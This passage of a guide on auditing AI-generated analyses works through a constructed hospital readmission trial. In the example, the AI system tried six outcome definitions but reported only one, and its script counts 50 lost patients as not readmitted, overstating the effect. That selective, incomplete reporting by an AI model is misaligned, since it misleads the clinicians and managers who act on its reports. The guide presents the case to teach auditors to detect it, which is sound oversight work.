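If an auditor gives an expert a long report and asks "Is this right?", the expert has to guess what the auditor needs. A narrower question takes less time to answer and makes two experts' answers easier to compare.

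| Vague question | Narrow question |
|---|---|
| Is the mouse study sound? | Can amounts measured at one moment show whether cells were making new nucleotides? If not, what measurement could? |
| Is the Alzheimer's result plausible? | What evidence is there that a neuron with little tau later becomes one with a lot? |
| Is this enzyme system new? | Do you know of any published, patented or unpublished description of these repeats beside this enzyme? |
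| Did the discount work? | Did anything else change between 2024 and 2025 that would make orders larger, such as the price of paper? |

When the problem is an ambiguous phrase, the auditor can copy a format from Hammad and Nojiri. Before generating code, their system picks out at most three risky phrases in the request. It explains why each is ambiguous and offers two readings, with a rewritten instruction for each. The expert only has to choose a reading or say that neither is right. With a limit of three, the auditor has to decide which ambiguities could change the result.

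For questions about a proof or an argument, Sienicki and Sienicki use four categories that also work well as possible answers:

- **Confirmed error:** the reviewer can point to a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample.
- **Unresolved gap:** a necessary step lacks sufficient justification.
- **Omission in the writing:** a derivation is missing, but a reader can supply it without changing the claim.
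- **Checking incomplete:** the reviewer didn't go deep enough to judge.

Experts need an option besides "correct" and "incorrect", because without one they may mark a step "correct" when they have only failed to find an error in it. They should also note which steps they worked through and which they accepted from other sources.

The auditor should send experts the original document rather than extracted text, because extraction can drop a bar or minus sign and cause a false alarm. The auditor should ask about correctness, novelty and credit separately, and may need different people for each. Someone who can check the statistics in the mouse study may not know who else works on brain cooling.

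Before sending a question, the auditor should work out what each possible answer would change. If the discount loses money on every large order, the owner should end it whatever caused the rise in orders, so the auditor doesn't need to ask anyone about the price of paper.

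## A complete audit worked through, and how to write the verdict

The case that follows is constructed. The hospital doesn't exist, and the numbers are small enough for a reader to recalculate.

A hospital tries out follow-up phone calls for patients who have just gone home. It assigns 800 patients at random, half to the calls and half to usual care, and gives the records to an AI system, which reports:

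> The programme cut readmission from 20.0% (80 of 400) to 14.0% (56 of 400), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.2).

The system also provides its script, the data file, the run log and the raw reasoning trace. The hospital wants to know whether this evidence is good enough to justify offering the calls to every patient.

### The checks that pass

The script's hash appears in the run log, so the reported run used this version. Rerunning it on a clean machine gives 80 and 56 again, as reported.

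The arithmetic is right too. For two groups with readmission rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With rates of 0.20 and 0.14 and 400 patients in each group, the standard error is 0.0265, so the interval is 6.0 ± 5.2 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.023. The reasoning trace contains the same calculation, and each step follows from the one before.

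An auditor who stopped here could truthfully write that the result reproduces and the reasoning is valid, and the hospital would probably take that as a yes.

### Fifty patients with no known outcome

The data file has a column called `followup`, which contains the word "lost" for 40 patients in the programme group and 10 in the usual-care group. Nobody knows whether these patients were readmitted. But the report divides by 400 in both groups, so the script must have counted them somehow. This line is responsible:

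```
patients["readmitted"] = patients["readmit_date"].notna()
```

`notna()` returns true if the cell contains a date. A patient lost to follow-up has no date, so the script counts that patient as not readmitted. The auditor confirms this with a test file of three invented patients: one readmitted, one not readmitted, and one lost to follow-up. The script gives a readmission rate of one in three, although the third patient's outcome is unknown.

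The mistake favours the programme, which lost four times as many patients. The table shows what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumption about the lost patients | Programme | Usual care | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None readmitted (the script) | 56 of 400, 14.0% | 80 of 400, 20.0% | Fall of 6.0 (0.8 to 11.2) |
| Left out of both groups | 56 of 360, 15.6% | 80 of 390, 20.5% | Fall of 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.4) |
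| All 40 in the programme readmitted, none of the other 10 | 96 of 400, 24.0% | 80 of 400, 20.0% | Rise of 4.0 |
| None of the 40 readmitted, all of the other 10 | 56 of 400, 14.0% | 90 of 400, 22.5% | Fall of 8.5 |

The second row assumes that the lost patients in each group went back to hospital as often as the rest of their group. Nobody has checked that either, so the row isn't a correction. The true difference for these 800 patients lies between the values in the last two rows.

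Both limits are far-fetched, so a more useful check is how few readmissions among the lost patients would undo the result. If 2 of the 10 lost usual-care patients were readmitted, about the normal rate for that group, the interval includes zero once 5 of the 40 lost programme patients were readmitted, and the fall disappears entirely at 26. Five of 40 is 12.5%, below the 15.6% among the programme patients the hospital followed, so the reported finding holds only if the lost programme patients were readmitted less often than those followed.

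The calls may still work. When the auditor left out the lost patients, the estimate fell only slightly, from 6.0 points to 5.0, but the data are now compatible with no effect.

### Six definitions of readmission

The hospital asked about "readmission" without defining it. According to the run log, the system tried periods of 7, 30 and 90 days, each with and without planned stays. It reported the result for 30 days, excluding planned stays, and didn't mention the other five definitions.

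If the six tests were independent and the calls had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The real chance is lower, though still above 5%, because the definitions overlap: anyone readmitted within 7 days is also readmitted within 30. Multiplying the p-value by six gives 0.14, which is a strict correction for overlapping tests. The auditor can test the other five definitions in a few minutes and should publish all six results.

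The reason given in the trace for choosing 30 days is that hospitals commonly use it. That may well be the real reason, but the system wrote it after seeing all six results, so the auditor can't rely on it.

### What the clinician has to settle

The correct row of the table depends on why the patients disappeared, and the data file doesn't record that. If they went to a different hospital, they count as readmitted, and regional records may show it. If they died, they could no longer be readmitted, and a programme with more deaths would appear to reduce readmission, so the hospital should count deaths and readmissions together. If they had recovered and stopped answering the phone, the script's assumption may be roughly right.

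A clinician also has to say which of the six definitions matters. A planned return for an operation isn't a failure of care, and the right period depends on how long the effect of a phone call could plausibly last. The auditor should ask the clinician to choose a definition before showing them the six results.

### Sorting the findings

The four outcomes from the audit of OpenAI's ten proofs work here as well, although the case is medical rather than mathematical.

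The way the script counts lost patients is a confirmed error, and anyone can reproduce it with the three-patient file. The report states that 14.0% of the programme group were readmitted, but nobody knows whether that is true.

The claim that the programme "cut" readmission depends on two assumptions that nobody has justified: that the uneven losses don't explain the difference, and that the system didn't choose the definition because of the result it gave.

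The report also doesn't say how the system calculated the interval. This is only an omission in the write-up, because the formula is in the script and adding it changes nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki classify a step in one of the ten proofs the same way, where the text calls a calculation "direct" without showing it. The five unreported definitions are not in this category, because mentioning them weakens the claim.

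Verification is incomplete for the data. The auditor had only the exported file and never compared its dates with the hospital's own records.

One grade for the whole report would hide these differences. The hospital needs a verdict on the claim it plans to act on, in words that a manager can use:

> The data do not establish that the programme reduces readmission. The reported fall of 6.0 points depends on counting 50 patients with unknown outcomes as not readmitted. Without these patients, the fall is 5.0 points (95% interval −0.5 to 10.4). The AI system also tried six definitions of readmission and reported one. The programme may still work. The hospital should trace the 50 patients before deciding.

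### What else goes into the report

After the verdict comes the scope, which here is one claim about readmission. The report should say that the audit didn't consider the cost of the calls or their effect on anything else. Next come the versions of the files and software, then a list of checks:

| Check | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Script's hash matches the log | Program | Passed |
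| Re-execution | Program | Passed |
| Difference and interval | Auditor, by hand | Passed |
| Steps of the reasoning trace | Auditor | Passed |
| Test with a lost patient | Auditor wrote it, program ran it | Found the counting error |
| Complete run log | AI reader, with each entry confirmed by the auditor | Found five unreported definitions |
| Reasons for the losses, choice of outcome | Clinician | No answer yet |
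| Data file against hospital records | Nobody | Not done |

The last part explains how to repeat the audit. It includes the command that runs the script, the test file and the expected output of each.

Most current guidance on reporting concerns tests of whole AI models, but much of it also applies to audits of reasoning. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum to report as the purpose, the method, the exact system and settings, the limitations, and any conflict of interest. It also calls for a confidence interval on almost every score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the interval runs from 74% to 89%. An auditor who reports the recall of an AI reader should also give a confidence interval.

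*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators who change their procedure along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Auditors should do the same. An auditor who tries three tolerances and reports only one has done what the AI system did with its six definitions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, also has a section on reporting.

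Published reports cover the auditors' own circumstances least fully. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, so a report that states and justifies its lack of outside review gets full marks for that item. In the hospital case, two sentences would be enough: "The hospital paid for two days' work. The auditor had the raw reasoning trace but no access to patient records."

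Academic proposals for audits have a similar weakness. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI components that operate together, found that over half of the documents don't specify who the auditor is, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard.

A verdict can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The hospital's verdict should lapse when someone traces the lost patients. The paper also recommends letting the audited company correct factual errors before publication, without giving it influence over the conclusions.

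### Saying what the AI did, and who signs

If an AI reader helped with the audit, the auditor should say how in the report. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish reviews a person wrote without significant AI help, reviews a person wrote with it, and reviews an AI led and a person then checked and adopted. They leave a review unclassified if the record doesn't show which kind it is, because a missing disclosure doesn't prove that nobody used AI.

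*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) points out that a one-line disclosure such as "an LLM was used for language editing" gives a reader little information about what the model did, and that nobody can verify it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that researchers archive the logs of their AI interactions for key results, as they would other primary research material. An auditor can likewise attach the AI reader's prompts and answers to the audit.

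The report should also name the model used as the reader, because a model from the same family as the audited system may share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) assumes that 90% of such a reader's misses have causes it shares with the audited system. In the paper's calculation, the reader catches about 10% of the faults that system missed. If the internal team reports only 60% of what the reader finds, 5.9% of the faults come to light. The 90% and the 60% are assumptions, so the 5.9% isn't a measurement, but it shows why a second opinion from a similar model may add very little.

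Under the protocol, a named person, never an AI system, signs the audit opinion, and that person must have the authority to withhold it. The report gives a reader's detection rate and false-flag rate together, or gives neither.

### Receipts

A receipt ties a verdict to the exact files that the auditor examined. For the hospital it could be a short text file, here with shortened hashes:

```
script     analysis.py     9f2c41...
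data       patients.csv    41be07...
run log    run.jsonl       c07d9a...
plan       audit_plan.md   5a18e3...
findings   findings.json   e3947b...
verdict    not established
signed     (name and date)
```

If the developer corrects the script, its hash changes and the receipt no longer covers it. The developer then can't present the old audit as approval of the new version, and someone has to repeat the affected checks.

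CrossAudit's receipts work similarly. As Dong describes them, each contains a digest, a single hash of all the findings and their labels ("verified" or "raised"). Anyone can recompute the digest with one command, so deleting a finding would make the check fail. If nobody has declared which company's model wrote the work, the receipt records that the auditor's independence could not be established. A separate ledger lists every model call, with its cost and a hash of the prompt.

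A receipt doesn't prove that the files were genuine when the auditor got them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of its work gets a 0. A log that the agent can't edit, but its provider can, gets a 1. Signed records whose hashes an outside witness holds get a 2. The top grade requires a protected computing environment that also prevents the provider from inventing records. The hospital's run log came from the developer's server, so it gets a 1. That is probably good enough here, since a dishonest developer would probably have removed the five extra definitions from the log.

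Authentic files can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that kept hashes of what it found at 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, its software had stopped reading at its built-in limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hashes were correct but may have covered only the first part of each file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the hospital's data file, the statement would be "800 patients assigned, 750 followed to the end, 50 lost for unknown reasons", and the auditor would have found the main problem before opening the script.

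The same company's records show why a receipt needs hashes rather than file sizes. Of 298 pages that had changed between two visits, 294 still had the same number of bytes.

When an auditor withdraws an objection, the old report and receipt should stay on file with the reason for the withdrawal, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend. Otherwise a reader who saw the first version can't tell whether the auditor corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure.

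### What to check first

Quick checks usually come first. In the hospital case, the hashes, the rerun and the arithmetic take perhaps an hour, and comparing the number of lost patients with the denominators takes a minute. Reading the full log takes longer.

The question for the clinician is an exception and should be sent on the first day, because the answer may take a week and could make other work pointless. If the hospital had already decided to drop the calls because the nurses have no time, nobody would need the audit.

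How far to go depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *r* the check's recall and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong claim, the check saves on average

*p* × *r* × *L*

Say the calls would cost the hospital 200,000 euros a year, and the auditor guesses that there is a 20% chance the claim is wrong. A check with 60% recall then saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 200,000, or 24,000 euros, and is well worth a day's work. If its false-positive rate is 10% and the claim passes, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to

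0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%

A second check of the same quality would save 12,000 euros. For a decision worth 300 euros, the first check would save only 36 euros, so the auditor might only rerun the script.

The 20% is a guess, so the auditor should try 5% and 40% as well. The formula leaves out the time spent on false alarms, and it overstates the value of a second check that tends to miss the same faults as the first. When patients could come to harm, *L* includes that harm as well as money.

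### When to stop

An audit can stop when each remaining check is either unlikely to change the decision or would take too much work. In the hospital case, testing whether the reasoning trace is faithful wouldn't change the advice to track down the 50 patients. The test would be worth doing if the hospital planned to use the same system for its next ten studies.

When an AI reads the same material repeatedly, the auditor should decide in advance when to stop. Under Dong's rule, recall has levelled off once another reading adds less than one percentage point. A Claude model met this rule, but its verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 faulty programs. The auditor should therefore check that the readings differ before applying the rule.

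If time or money runs out before every check is done, the auditor lists the remaining checks under "verification incomplete", with an estimate of what each would take. For the hospital, an entry might read: "Compare 50 randomly chosen readmission dates with the ward's records; half a day for someone with access."
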